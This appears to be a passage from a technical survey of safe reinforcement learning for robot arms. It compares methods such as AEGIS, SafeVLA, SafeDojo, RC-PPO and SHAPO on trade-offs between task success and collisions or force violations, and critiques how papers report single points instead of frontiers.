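With 50 test episodes, a success rate varies by about 7 points by chance, far less than the rise from 46% to 74%. Compared with the adaptive run from 0.3, the fixed multiplier has four more successes and one fewer safe success per 50 episodes. *SafeDojo* describes the fixed multiplier as trading safe success for success, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

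### Which methods gain and which only trade

Collision rates are published for each Level I task, so every method can be plotted for the full set. All the methods start from OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA trained by supervised learning on collision-free demonstrations. AEGIS is a filter that corrects this model's actions as it runs. PPO, WMPO and WoVR train the model for task success alone, and WMPO and WoVR do this inside a video model. SafeVLA trains it with a safety limit.

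| Method | Success | Episodes with a collision | Safe success | Share of successes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 52.1% | 36.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 18.5% | 28.5% | 12% |
| PPO | 54.1% | 38.6% | 39.9% | 26% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 28.8% | 45.0% | 17% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 35.6% | 44.9% | 26% |
| WoVR | 50.6% | 40.5% | 37.6% | 26% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 27.3% | 53.3% | 17% |

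AEGIS lowers the supervised model's collision rate by 18 points, but it also lowers the success rate by 20 points. SafeVLA lowers collisions by 7 points without lowering success. SafeDojo improves both and dominates every method except AEGIS. SafeDojo and SafeVLA have the same value in the last column, with collisions in 17% of their successes, but SafeDojo succeeds 10 points more often.

AEGIS also sacrifices a lot of task success for its low collision rate. A robot that refused a random 32% of its tasks and ran SafeDojo on the rest would collide just as rarely and succeed in about 44% of episodes. AEGIS is therefore below the upper hull of these methods, even though none of them dominates it.

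Some of SafeDojo's lead may come from training a separate policy for each task, as WMPO also does. WoVR trains one policy for each group of four tasks, and SafeVLA appears to do the same.

SafeDojo's lead nearly disappears at Level II, where the obstacles are in positions the policies didn't train on. SafeDojo succeeds in 57.0% of episodes and collides in 26%, while SafeVLA succeeds in 56.5% and collides in 24%. AEGIS succeeds in 33.1% and collides in 11.5%. If SafeVLA refused enough tasks to match that collision rate, it would succeed in 27% of episodes, so AEGIS is now on the hull. From AEGIS to SafeVLA, success rises by 1.9 points for each extra point of collisions.

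*SafeDojo* also includes tests on real arms, with ten trials of each of five tasks. It doesn't report collision rates for these tests, but the rates of success and safe success limit the possible collision rates enough to rank some methods. SafeDojo succeeded in 76% of trials and succeeded safely in 70%, so it collided in at most 30%. WoVR succeeded in 66% but safely in only 22%, so it collided in at least 44%. SafeDojo therefore dominates WoVR on the real arms. It also dominates WMPO, which succeeded in 52% of trials but safely in only 18%, and so collided in at least 34%.

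### Why AEGIS does worse in the rerun

The poor result for AEGIS is surprising, because Hu and colleagues designed the filter and reported that it raises success. In their system, a vision-language model names the object most likely to get in the way, and cameras locate it. The program then encloses the object and the gripper in ellipsoids. If h is the distance between the two, the filter chooses the action closest to the VLA's own choice that satisfies

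$$\dot h \ge -10\,h$$

The gap's closing speed is limited to 20 cm per second when the gap is 2 cm wide and 10 cm per second when it is 1 cm wide. An action that already meets this limit passes through unchanged.

The original tests used a different VLA, π0.5. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reran AEGIS in November 2026, also with π0.5, and got similar figures. The arrows in the table run from the VLA alone to the VLA with AEGIS.

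| Test | VLA | Success | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, both levels | π0.5 | 57.8% → 67.5% | 82.9% → 31.1% |
| *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair* | π0.5 | 62.8% with AEGIS | 35.3% with AEGIS |
| *SafeDojo*, Level I | OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% → 32.4% | 36.1% → 18.5% |
| *SafeDojo*, Level II | OpenVLA-OFT | 52.1% → 33.1% | 29.4% → 11.5% |

The discrepancy most likely comes from the VLA to which the filter was applied. Without the filter, π0.5 collides in 83% of episodes, and Hu and colleagues observe that its collisions often ruin the task, for example when a toppled obstacle hides the target. Preventing those collisions therefore lets many more episodes succeed. The supervised model in the rerun was trained on collision-free demonstrations and collided much less often, so the filter had fewer failures to prevent.

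The filter can also cause failures. Hu and colleagues report that avoiding an obstacle may move the arm to positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, where the VLA behaves erratically and never gets back to the goal. *DetAug* (2026) describes a similar problem with a policy that reads object positions directly from the simulator. With AEGIS, this policy avoided most collisions but rarely succeeded, often running out of time because it couldn't find a way around the obstacle.

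A shorter time limit explains a little more. In the *SafeDojo* rerun, AEGIS's episodes on the Long tasks appear to stop at 500 steps, whereas Hu and colleagues allowed 550. SafeVLA's episodes on those tasks in the same rerun average 525 steps at Level I and 554 at Level II. Even without the Long tasks, the filter still lowers Level I success from 54.5% to 38.8%.

Studies also differ in the information they give the filter and in what they count as a collision. *VLPSA* (2026) gives the filter the correct name of the obstacle and checks all contacts in the simulation. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) takes obstacle positions from the simulator, which removes errors in locating them. AEGIS protects only the gripper, so a check that includes the rest of the arm can find collisions the filter was not designed to prevent.

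The same filter is therefore a gain with one VLA and a trade-off with another. Even with π0.5, AEGIS cut success by 8 points while cutting collisions by 43 on the Long tasks in the original tests, where the gripper was free to rotate.

### Penalising contact and penalising closeness

AEGIS acts before the arm touches anything, whereas an ordinary collision penalty applies only after contact. In November 2026, Hao compared a penalty for contact with a penalty for being close to an obstacle. A simulated arm had to reach past two pillars it couldn't see. The pillars' positions varied by only up to 15 mm, so the arm could learn roughly where they were. Training used pillars with a radius of 30 mm, and the tests also used thicker ones.

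The contact penalty applies to every step inside a pillar. The closeness penalty starts 80 mm from the surface and grows as the gap narrows. Runs with the closeness penalty keep the default contact penalty of 0.2.

| Penalty | Smallest gap to a pillar | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | Safe success, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact, 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Contact, 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
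| Contact, 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Closeness, 0.75 | 25.0 mm | 91.0% | 51.8% |
| Closeness, 1.5 | 46.5 mm | 95.2% | 89.8% |
| Closeness, 3 | 67.8 mm | 55.6% | 54.4% |

Making the contact penalty 25 times larger changes almost nothing. Each extra step lowers the reward by 0.05 plus the distance to the goal in metres, or about half a point at most. At a penalty of 5, one step inside a pillar therefore lowers the reward as much as ten or more extra steps, about the length of a whole episode. Going around is already the better choice, and a larger penalty does not reward going around by a wider margin.

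A penalty of 10 cuts collisions with the 30 mm pillars from 6.5% of episodes to 1.0%, and the gap grows to slightly more than the 15 mm by which a pillar can drift. An arm that can't detect the drift would need about that much room to be safe, which may be why the gap grew. But the success rate, including unsafe successes, falls from 99% to about 91%. That looks like a move along a trade-off between success and safety, although one failed seed out of ten could account for most of the drop. The seeds varied widely, and only three kept a gap of more than 20 mm.

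The closeness penalty gives a much clearer curve. With the 55 mm pillars, the three weights lead to collisions in 42.8%, 5.8% and 1.4% of episodes. Adding these to the safe success rates gives total success rates of about 95%, 96% and 56%. The curve is flat down to a collision rate of about 6% and then drops sharply. Part of the drop comes from three of the ten training seeds at the largest weight, which barely learned to reach the goal. The other seven averaged only 76% to 79% on the 30 mm pillars, so the failed seeds don't explain the whole drop.

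### When the arm stops touching anything

The arm in Hao's test never needs to touch a pillar. A collision penalty can do more damage when the task itself requires contact, as Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, found with a simulated arm that has to press a button on a box. It may touch the button with any part of its body, but touching the rest of the box costs

$$0.2\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{F}{20}\right)$$

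per step, where F is the largest contact force. The reward for pressing is 2.5 times the distance the button moves. If the simulator measures distance in metres and force in newtons, as is usual, holding the button down by 1 cm earns 0.025 per step. Pushing against the box with just 2.5 newtons cancels that out.

Braun and colleagues then made the collision penalty much larger. Their comparison method, Domino, trains several policies at once to do the task in different ways. With the larger penalty, its policies avoided all contact and received almost no return. Domino requires each policy to reach only half of the best return found so far, so the requirement probably had little effect once that return was close to zero.

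Pressing the button was still worthwhile under the larger penalty. The paper's own method first searches over whole movements and then gives successful ones to the policies as examples. Its return also fell, but all its policies still pressed the button. Domino's policies were therefore stuck at a local optimum well below the best return. An engineer who plotted only Domino's results would see success disappear as the penalty rose and might wrongly conclude that the button can't be pressed safely.

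The near-zero returns can't go on a plot of success against collisions, because the return already includes the collision penalty. But arms that touch nothing belong at the bottom-left corner of that plot, with no success and no collisions.

### Limits on contact force

When a task requires contact, a limit on force makes more sense than a ban on touching. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick small objects out of a person's palm without pressing on the hand with more than 50 newtons. Raising the weight of a force term in the reward from 0 to 1 cut the share of simulated attempts that exceeded this limit from 52% to 13%, with no change in completion time, so the curve seems nearly flat over this range. At weight 2, the robot moved too cautiously.

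Mulkana and colleagues kept the weight at 2 and added terms for smooth movement and for slowing down near the hand. The resulting policy had the fastest safe completion time of all the versions and exceeded the limit in only 0.2% of attempts, so the caution seen at weight 2 without these terms wasn't necessary for safety.

Their force term doesn't treat 50 newtons as a limit. It has one formula for forces up to 50 newtons and another for larger ones, but both simplify to

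$$50-F$$

so the robot loses one point per newton on either side of the limit. Contact also earns a bonus of 500. At weight 1, touching the hand therefore pays off up to a force of 550 newtons, although a gentler touch pays more. The sweep varies the price of force, while the limit affects only how the researchers count violations.

The final policy also did better than two methods that train with an explicit constraint. It succeeded in 87.2% of attempts and violated the limit in 0.2%. CPO succeeded in 33.3% and violated the limit in 2.4%. SAC-Lagrangian, which uses an adjustable multiplier, had the same violation rate as the final policy but succeeded in only 55.6%. In 360 handovers from real people, the forces stayed below 10 newtons, but a filter also capped the robot's speed at about 0.8 metres per second, so the handovers don't show how safe the policy would be on its own.

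A policy can also take the force limit as an input. *FORGE* (2024) does this for assembly tasks and penalises only the force above the limit. It reports that loose-fitting parts need little force, so a fairly low limit works without tuning, while tight-fitting parts need a higher one. The success curve for a loose-fitting part should therefore stay flat until the limit is low. For a tight-fitting part, success should fall sharply once the limit drops below the force needed to push the part in.

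*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) sweeps the force limit for one insertion policy and compares it with a policy that isn't given the limit. The second policy's safe success rate can rise as the limit loosens even though its behaviour stays the same. For example, if a robot always inserts the part, with a peak force of 10, 20, 30 or 40 newtons in equal shares of episodes, raising the limit from 10 to 40 newtons in steps of 10 lifts its safe success rate from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%. This curve reflects only the distribution of the robot's peak forces, even though it looks like a steady trade-off. The policy that is given the limit changes how hard it pushes the part forward, so its curve can include a real response to the limit.

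## How far a change of algorithm moves the curve

When a new algorithm improves the trade-off, the curve moves up and to the left. The upward shift is the extra success at the same number of violations, and the sideways shift is the drop in violations at the same success rate. For a small improvement, the upward shift is roughly the slope times the sideways shift. Where success rises by 0.1 percentage points per violation, 2 extra points of success are the same improvement as 20 fewer violations. A small gain in success on a flat stretch of the curve can therefore look large when a paper reports it as a reduction in violations.

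Hypervolume summarizes the whole curve in one number. It is measured from a reference point, usually a corner of the plot with low success and high violations. Researchers have to choose this point, and a different choice can change which algorithm scores higher.

### Two curves that cross

Here are two invented algorithms, each run at three levels of caution:

| Average cost | Success, algorithm A | Success, algorithm B |
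|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 40 | 66% | 80% |

If straight lines join the points, the curves cross at a cost of 22.5, where both algorithms succeed 62.5% of the time. A is 10 points ahead at a cost of 10, and B is 14 points ahead at a cost of 40. A reaches 50% success at a cost of 5 and B at 10. A reaches 66% at a cost of 40 and B at 26.

The hypervolume gives a different winner depending on the reference point:

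| Reference point | Area for A | Area for B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 40, success 0% | 2,390 | 2,300 |
| Cost 60, success 0% | 3,710 | 3,900 |
| Cost 40, success 50% | 415 | 450 |

Hypervolume is often calculated from only the area that the measured policies dominate, without the lines joining them. With the reference point at a cost of 60 and a success rate of 0%, A then wins by 3,520 to 3,300. If the researchers run B at one more setting and get 65% success at a cost of 25, exactly on B's existing line, B's area rises to 3,525 and B wins, although the algorithm is no better than before. Hypervolumes are therefore only comparable if both algorithms are run at similar numbers of settings, spread over similar ranges.

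A is the better choice for a cost budget of 10, and B for a budget of 40. Between those budgets, a mixture of the two can beat either alone. For example, mixing A's middle policy with B's riskiest one gives a success rate of 68% at a cost of 22.5.

### A change to the gradient

To measure a shift properly, a study has to sweep the same control for the old and new methods. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) did this in *SHAPO* for a learner with a PID-updated multiplier. SHAPO changes each update by first finding the small change to the policy that would lower the penalised score most. It then calculates the gradient at this worse policy and uses it to update the original one.

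This makes the learner react more strongly to rare actions that turn out badly. In a simplified analysis with a single situation and a bell curve of possible actions, the gradient from a harmful action grows by a factor of

$$\Big(1-\frac{\rho}{a}\Big)\,e^{\rho a-\rho^2/2}$$

Here a is the action's distance from the average action in standard deviations, and ρ is the size of the deliberate worsening. With ρ at 0.1, a harmful action three standard deviations from the average has 30% more influence on an update than usual, while an equally rare good action has 24% less. The setting that most often worked best in the experiments corresponds to a ρ of about 0.014, which changes the influence of each by only about 4%, so any large effect must build up over many updates.

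Mani and colleagues varied the multiplier's starting value with and without SHAPO. They report that SHAPO gave a better trade-off at every value, but they show this only in a plot and don't quantify the shift. Each point averages five seeds and has an ellipse showing the standard error. Two such ellipses can be separate even when chance could explain the difference between the points.

The sweep's curve is also unusual because it measures safety during training. In the two Safety Gym tasks, the violation axis shows the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. The starting multiplier mostly affects early training, because the PID controller later steers every run towards the same budget. The curve may therefore shift even when the finished policies are almost unchanged.

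A further test, by Mani and colleagues, helps distinguish a shift of the curve from a move along it. When they applied the deliberate worsening only to the critic, the network that estimates future rewards and costs, return rose but cost could rise too, which might only be a move along the curve. Applying the worsening only to the policy made training markedly safer, and applying it to both worked best.

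### A change to the starting conditions

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) kept the learning algorithms and changed the situations in which the agent practises. Its frontier comes from one toy task, in which an agent falls down a map at constant speed and shifts left or right to avoid obstacles. Of the standard starting positions, 90% are easy, 9.99% are impossible and 0.01% are hard but solvable.

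The FGE method trains a classifier to predict which starts the agent can survive, and draws 88% of its starts from those still marked as unsolved. Once the agent has mastered the easy starts, the impossible and hard ones remain in this group, so hard starts make up about 0.09% of practice, nine times the standard share. Another 10% of starts come from a rehearsal list of positions the agent has survived but now handles badly. A hard start can join this list after one lucky success, and the agent may then practise it far more often.

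So and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian over a range of multipliers and SauteRL, which shows the agent its remaining safety budget, over a range of penalties. They did this with standard starts and again with FGE. They report that FGE greatly expands the frontier for both learners, but they don't quantify the shift. The plot shows individual runs, and the study uses three seeds for its error bars.

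Both axes differ from the usual ones. The reward is for using little control effort, and the safety axis is coverage, the share of solvable starting conditions in which the agent stays safe. If coverage weights each condition by its standard frequency, solving every hard one adds only about 0.01 percentage points, so a visible improvement requires a measure that gives hard conditions more weight. The "coverage gain" measure from So and colleagues counts only solvable conditions in which standard training failed with every seed. Standard training scores zero on this measure by definition, so they use a separate measure for conditions that a new method loses.

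### 75 reward settings against one method

*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a new method with a much wider sweep of its baseline. The robot has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region, using as little energy as possible. The frontier plots safe success against energy or effort, because the reach rate counts only episodes without a safety violation.

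The new method, RC-PPO, takes a cost limit as an input. For each starting position, it searches for the lowest limit at which the robot still reaches the goal. The baseline is ordinary PPO with the reward

$$r = R\,\mathbf{1}[\text{at goal}] - P\,\mathbf{1}[\text{not at goal}] - \beta c$$

where c is the energy cost of a step. The researchers tried five values of R, five of P and three of β, a total of 75 combinations, and RC-PPO beat the entire front that PPO produced. Multiplying R, P and β by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged. If R and P both rise in tenfold steps, the 75 combinations therefore pose only 43 different problems.

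The study gives exact figures for swinging a pendulum upright. RESPO, another method in the table, adjusts its multipliers during training.

| Method | Reach rate | Energy cost | Energy cost with large motor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 100% | 35.3 | 132.9 |
| RESPO | 100% | 92.0 | 179.2 |
| PPO, β = 0.1 | 100% | 97.7 | 150.2 |
| PPO, β = 10 | 31% | – | – |

At the same reach rate, RC-PPO uses 62% less energy than the next best method. With large motor noise, the gap shrinks to 12%, so the size of the shift depends heavily on the test conditions. Moving along PPO's curve by raising β from 0.1 to 10 cuts the reach rate by 69 points.

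The study attributes the gap to a better formulation of the problem, and supports this with a small example. A robot starts at A or B equally often. From A, it can reach one goal at a cost of 10 for a reward of 10, or another at a cost of 20 for a reward of 20. From B, it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 for a reward of 20, or give up at zero cost. The lowest-cost policy that always reaches a goal has an average cost of 20. No penalty weight w produces this policy, because the robot picks the lower-cost goal from A only if w is above 1, and heads for the goal from B only if w is below 2/3.

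A cost budget of 20 doesn't help either. The highest-reward policy within that budget goes to the high-cost goal when it starts at A, and stops before reaching a goal in a third of the episodes that start at B. Its average reward is 16.7 (the paper reports 23.3), compared with 15 for the policy that always reaches a goal.

The example only works because the goals have different rewards. If every goal gave a reward of 20, any weight between 0 and 2/3 would produce the right policy. In the sweep, PPO gets the same reward for every goal, so the example can't explain the sweep's result.

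A more likely explanation is that PPO's reward also favours speed. The robot loses P for every step it is not at the goal, and discounting shrinks the goal reward by 1% per step. With P at 1 and β at 0.1, the robot can use up to 10 extra units of energy to arrive one step earlier without lowering its total reward. RC-PPO's pendulum saves energy by swinging back and forth for longer. PPO may therefore have been solving a different problem at many of the 75 settings, in which case poor optimisation is not the main reason for the gap.

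RC-PPO has since become the baseline. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained RC-PPO and their own method, RAPCPO, for the same number of iterations. RC-PPO reached the goal in 62% of episodes on a navigation task and 74% on an aircraft task, compared with 78% and 89% for RAPCPO. Pan and colleagues also ran RC-PPO for twice as long and use those results in their main plots.

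RAPCPO has its own curve because the operator can set p, the required probability of safely reaching the goal. On a hopping robot with p set to 0, the robot barely moved. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high reach rates at moderate extra cost. From 0.8 to 1, the cost rose sharply and the reach rate hardly improved, so the curve has a knee. Pan and colleagues set the budget for methods that take a cost budget to RAPCPO's average cost. This makes the comparison fair at that cost, but it doesn't show whether the curves cross elsewhere.

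Changing the learning signal within RAPCPO moved the reach rate more than switching from RC-PPO to RAPCPO did. Making the signal for reaching the goal vary with the robot's state along the way, instead of arriving only at the goal, raised the reach rate by 33 to 62 percentage points on four tasks. Pan and colleagues don't list the costs alongside these rates, so some of the gain could come with higher energy use.

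### Tuning and chance

Most new methods get more tuning than the methods they are compared with. Mani and colleagues kept their baselines at optimised settings from open-source libraries and searched a grid for SHAPO's two extra settings. If a grid has nine equally good settings, the best average will be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value by luck alone, unless the researchers retest the best setting on new seeds. Luck is unlikely to explain all of SHAPO's gains, though, because many settings beat the baseline on the navigation task where Mani and colleagues compared settings.

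*SB-TRPO* gives another example of unequal tuning. Its safety bias, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the largest available cost reduction that each update must achieve. The paper varies this bias up to 1, where the idealised rule becomes CPO, an older algorithm. The results form a roughly straight frontier with most of the baselines below it. But the baselines ran at their default settings with a cost budget of zero, and looser budgets could have moved them along their own curves.

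Default settings can also make a baseline look worse than it is. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), the baselines trained badly on a driving task until the researchers reduced how far the policy could change per update. The study compares each algorithm with and without the proposed component at the same cost limit. On several tasks, that limit is 0.1, because a limit of 0 produced robots that rarely failed but learned almost nothing. A comparison at one limit can show that the component helps there, but not how far it moves the rest of the curve.

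In Tomilin and colleagues' box-pushing task, retuning PPO changed the rewards far more than switching between constrained methods did. With ordinary tuning, none of the seven safe-learning methods in their benchmark performed best across all eight tasks.

Their margin of about 22% either side of a five-run average would mean a margin of about 31% for the difference between two such averages. A study with five seeds per method could therefore easily miss a real improvement of 15%, or find an apparent one by chance.

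How much the algorithm matters relative to the caution setting varies by task. In *HASARD* (2025), replacing the gradient-updated multiplier with a PID-updated one raises the reward on Volcanic Venture by 2.8 at almost the same cost, which is about a ninth of the reward range covered by the penalty sweep. On Precipice Plunge, the same replacement raises the reward by 84, nearly twice the range of the sweep. The gradient-updated method trained so badly on that task that fixing its training mattered more than choosing the trade-off between reward and cost.

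### Getting closer to the frontier, or moving it

A better optimiser can't move the true frontier. The multiplier update rules, SHAPO's gradient and ShieldVLA's gate all leave the robot and its task unchanged, so they can at most close the gap between the trained policies and the best possible ones. The shift they produce depends on the size of that gap, so a method that gains 20 points over a badly trained baseline may gain almost nothing over a well-trained one.

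FGE belongs in this group too, even though it changes the training data. With a fixed penalty weight and perfect training, the best action in a hard starting position doesn't depend on how often the agent starts there. Practising hard starts more often therefore helps the agent find a policy that was already available. A robot that learns only from recordings, however, may have no way to discover a safe route that none of them contains, so adding recordings can raise the best result it can learn. A robot free to practise could have found that route without them.

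Better sensors can move the true frontier. With a camera, the arm in Hao's tests could pass closer to the drifting pillars without touching them, and so take shorter paths at the same collision rate. New actions can also move the frontier. A wheeled robot that can reverse out of a tight corner has safe policies that a forward-only robot lacks.

When a new method changes both the optimiser and the sensors, researchers can separate the two effects by giving the old algorithm the new sensors. They can also train the old algorithm for twice as long. If it catches up, the new one learns faster but doesn't reach a better frontier. In small simulated worlds, researchers can also calculate the best policy exactly, as Brahmanage and Kumar did, and measure how far each algorithm falls short of it.

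## How often papers report one point instead of a curve

Comparing two algorithms along the whole curve requires several points for each, and many papers publish only one. Nobody seems to have published a count of these papers. The closest evidence is in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), which reviews nine groups of robot-control methods. For seven of these groups, neither the main papers nor the public supplements gave clear counts of safety events, human interventions and recoveries. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists standardised evaluation among the field's open problems.

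### A count of 20 papers

A count of 20 papers from 2025 and 2026 gives a rough idea of how often papers report one point instead of a curve. The papers came from nine arXiv searches in early December 2026 and from a list of known papers. A paper qualified if its text showed which settings it compared.

| What the paper reports | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| One setting per trained method | 5 |
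| One point per finished model | 4 |
| Two or three settings, for several methods | 5 |
| Several settings, for the authors' own method only | 3 |
| Four or more settings, for at least one existing method | 3 |

This isn't a rate for the whole field, because some of the search terms favoured papers that vary the limit, which makes sweeps look more common than they are. Sweeps may also be undercounted, because the classification of 17 papers is based on the passages about their experimental settings and may miss a sweep in an appendix.

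All three curves come from benchmarks or studies of existing algorithms. None of the 13 papers that propose a method compares it with older ones at four or more settings. The last row contains Spoor and colleagues, *HASARD* and *OmniPiano* (2026), in which robot hands learn to play the piano. *OmniPiano* trains two algorithms, CPO and CUP, under power-related cost budgets of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. CPO plays more accurately at the two looser budgets than at the two tighter ones, but CUP has its lowest final accuracy at the loosest budget. Testing only one budget would not have shown these differences. When trained under the strictest budget, both algorithms end up exceeding it, so neither has a point at 4.32.

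The three papers that vary only their own method compare it with older methods at a single setting. *SafeDojo* tries four starting multipliers at one budget. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports its main results at a strict limit of 5 and separately tests how its own trade-off changes as the limit rises. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) sets limits at 25%, 50% and 75% of an unconstrained robot's cost and reports stable results even at 25%. That limit is loose by the usual standards, since OmniSafe's unconstrained Ant has a cost of 933, and 25% of that is 233, more than nine times the customary budget of 25.

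### When one point is enough

A single point per method can settle a comparison if one policy dominates the other. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests two filters that override unsafe actions on the Goal and Circle tasks. With the more reliable filter, the robot has no violations and earns at least as much reward as CPO and an unconstrained robot. If the unconstrained robot is well trained, the frontier is flat, so there is no trade-off to plot. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) uses a single limit of 25 and reports that its method is as safe as two very cautious methods and earns more reward.

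In other papers, one point per method doesn't show which method is better. In *Safety Modulation* (2025), CPO earns more reward than the new method on Goal but goes far over the cost limit. The new method may be better, or it may only be more cautious. Running it at the same cost as CPO would show which. In *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025), one baseline has the fewest violations but an unacceptably low reward, which a looser safety setting might have raised to an acceptable level.

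The choice of limit can also hide differences between methods. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) normally sets a separate limit for each task, but also tests a limit of 20 on all of them. With that limit, the four methods earn rewards between 0.73 and 1.90 on Push, which are too low to tell the methods apart. Choosing a limit that separates the methods better is reasonable, but it also determines which part of the curve the reader sees.

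Testing at two or three limits at least checks whether the ranking of methods holds when the limit changes. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) adds limits of 1.5 and 2.0, and its method still gets more reward than the baselines late in training on all four tasks. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) uses limits of 10 and 50 for a simulated humanoid and 3 and 15 for a robot driving in a circle, a factor of five apart in each case.

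### Ranking by cost saved and reward lost

Without a curve, researchers need some other rule for comparing a cautious policy with a bold one. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use a ratio. Their method, SafeQIL, learns from 40 human demonstrations per task, without access to the costs. They compare it with ICRL and VICRL, which infer the constraints from demonstrations, and SAC-GAIL, which imitates the demonstrator. The reference point is soft actor-critic (SAC) trained without constraints:

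$$\rho=\frac{(C_{\text{SAC}}-C)/C_{\text{SAC}}}{(R_{\text{SAC}}-R)/R_{\text{SAC}}}$$

The ratio divides the share of SAC's cost that a method eliminates by the share of SAC's reward that it loses. A higher ratio is supposed to be better. Papadopoulos and Vouros also calculate a pessimistic ratio by adding one standard deviation to each average cost and subtracting one standard deviation from each average reward. The table gives the standard ratio, then the pessimistic one. A dash means that the cost was higher than SAC's.

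| Method | Goal | Circle | Button | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 0.38, 0.32 | 1.71, 1.50 | 0.64, 0.39 | 0.54, 0.37 |
| ICRL, setting 2 | –, – | 1.06, 0.66 | 0.26, – | 0.17, 0.06 |
| ICRL, setting 7 | 0.13, – | 1.06, 0.76 | 0.28, 0.17 | 1.16, 0.23 |
| VICRL | –, – | 1.78, 1.76 | 0.51, 0.32 | 0.11, 0.04 |
| SAC-GAIL | 0.12, – | 1.14, 0.88 | 0.68, 0.34 | 1.30, 0.58 |

SafeQIL has the best ratio on Goal, 0.38, but it does worse than a simple mix of SAC and standing still. A robot that stands still on Goal earns no reward and commits no violations. If it stood still in 30% of episodes and ran SAC in the rest, it would save 30% of the cost and lose 30% of the reward, for a ratio of 1. It would match SafeQIL's cost of 34.2 and earn a reward of about 19.1, compared with SafeQIL's 5.3. Every method on Goal does worse than this mix, and the same is true on Button if standing still incurs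 no cost there.

On a concave frontier, the ratio is also highest for the least cautious policy. Take E in the cluttered room (cost 60, return 23) as the reference. D halves the cost to 30 and loses 4% of the return, so its ratio is 11.5, compared with 3.8 for B and 1.8 for A. D therefore ranks first even for an engineer with a budget of 25, which D exceeds.

The ratio is not meaningful when a method earns more reward than the reference. On Push, the human demonstrator earned 7.46 with no violations, while SAC earned 1.50 with a safety cost of 245. The human dominates every algorithm in the study but would get the lowest ratio, −0.25.

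Very different policies can also have the same ratio. On Circle, the two ICRL settings both score 1.06, though one has a reward of 28.4 at a cost of 178 and the other has a reward of 8.2 at a cost of 34.

On Button, SAC-GAIL has the best standard ratio, but SafeQIL has the best pessimistic one. The standard deviations come from only three training seeds, so this reversal is weak evidence for either method. Papadopoulos and Vouros publish the rewards and costs behind every ratio, so readers can plot them.

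### Finished models with no caution setting

Benchmarks of finished models have a better reason to report single points, because a released vision-language-action model usually has no budget or penalty weight to vary. The four such benchmarks in the count are one by Luo and colleagues plus *MANIGUARD*, *SafeVLA-Bench* and *SafeManip* (2026).

To avoid rewarding models that stall early, *SafeManip* divides violations by the number of events that could have led to one, and reports how much of the task the model reached. *SafeVLA-Bench* checks for safe failures in which the robot touched nothing. It found none in 70 of its 81 combinations of model and task, so inaction explains little of its results.

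*SafeVLA-Bench* scores 24 models on the LIBERO tabletop tasks, the RoboCasa-365 kitchen tasks or both. By default, an episode is unsafe if, for example, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons or the robot moves a bystander object by more than 5 mm. On the LIBERO Goal tasks, π0.5 is unsafe in 32.5% of episodes and GR00T-N1.7 in 33.0%, so they look equally safe. But they break different rules:

| Model | Unsafe episodes | Too much force | Bystander object moved |
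|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 32.5% | 23.5% | 9.5% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 33.0% | 16.0% | 18.5% |

Someone with fragile glasses next to the target would probably choose π0.5, and someone worried about hard impacts would choose GR00T-N1.7.

The threshold matters even more than the type of violation. These are the average shares of episodes with no violation when only the force limit changes:

| Force limit | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
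|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |

On the kitchen tasks, the average violation rate falls from 74% to 23%, although the robots move exactly as before. Their success rates stay the same, so every point on the plot shifts horizontally.

*SafeVLA-Bench* reports that rankings stay similar under moderate changes of threshold, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means an identical order. That average includes 33 of the 90 comparisons in which the new threshold changed no scores, and the average for the other 57 is 0.75. When the force limit rises to 500 newtons, the model with the highest safety rate changes in all five groups of tasks, counting a new tie for first place as a change.

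A curve drawn through the finished models wouldn't describe a trade-off. Five kitchen models that faced the same starting conditions have success rates from 43.1% to 81.9%, with violation rates between 48.0% and 51.1%. The frontier through them would gain about 20 points of success for each extra point of violations, and no robot can improve that much by being less careful. The better models are more skilled, and the differences in violation rate are small enough to be chance.

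A yes-or-no score also doesn't record how long violations last. On LIBERO, the longest stretch above the force limit in a violating episode is typically one control step, while a displaced object typically stays displaced for 42 steps. A cost that added 1 per unsafe step would therefore count a typical displacement 42 times as heavily as a typical force violation.

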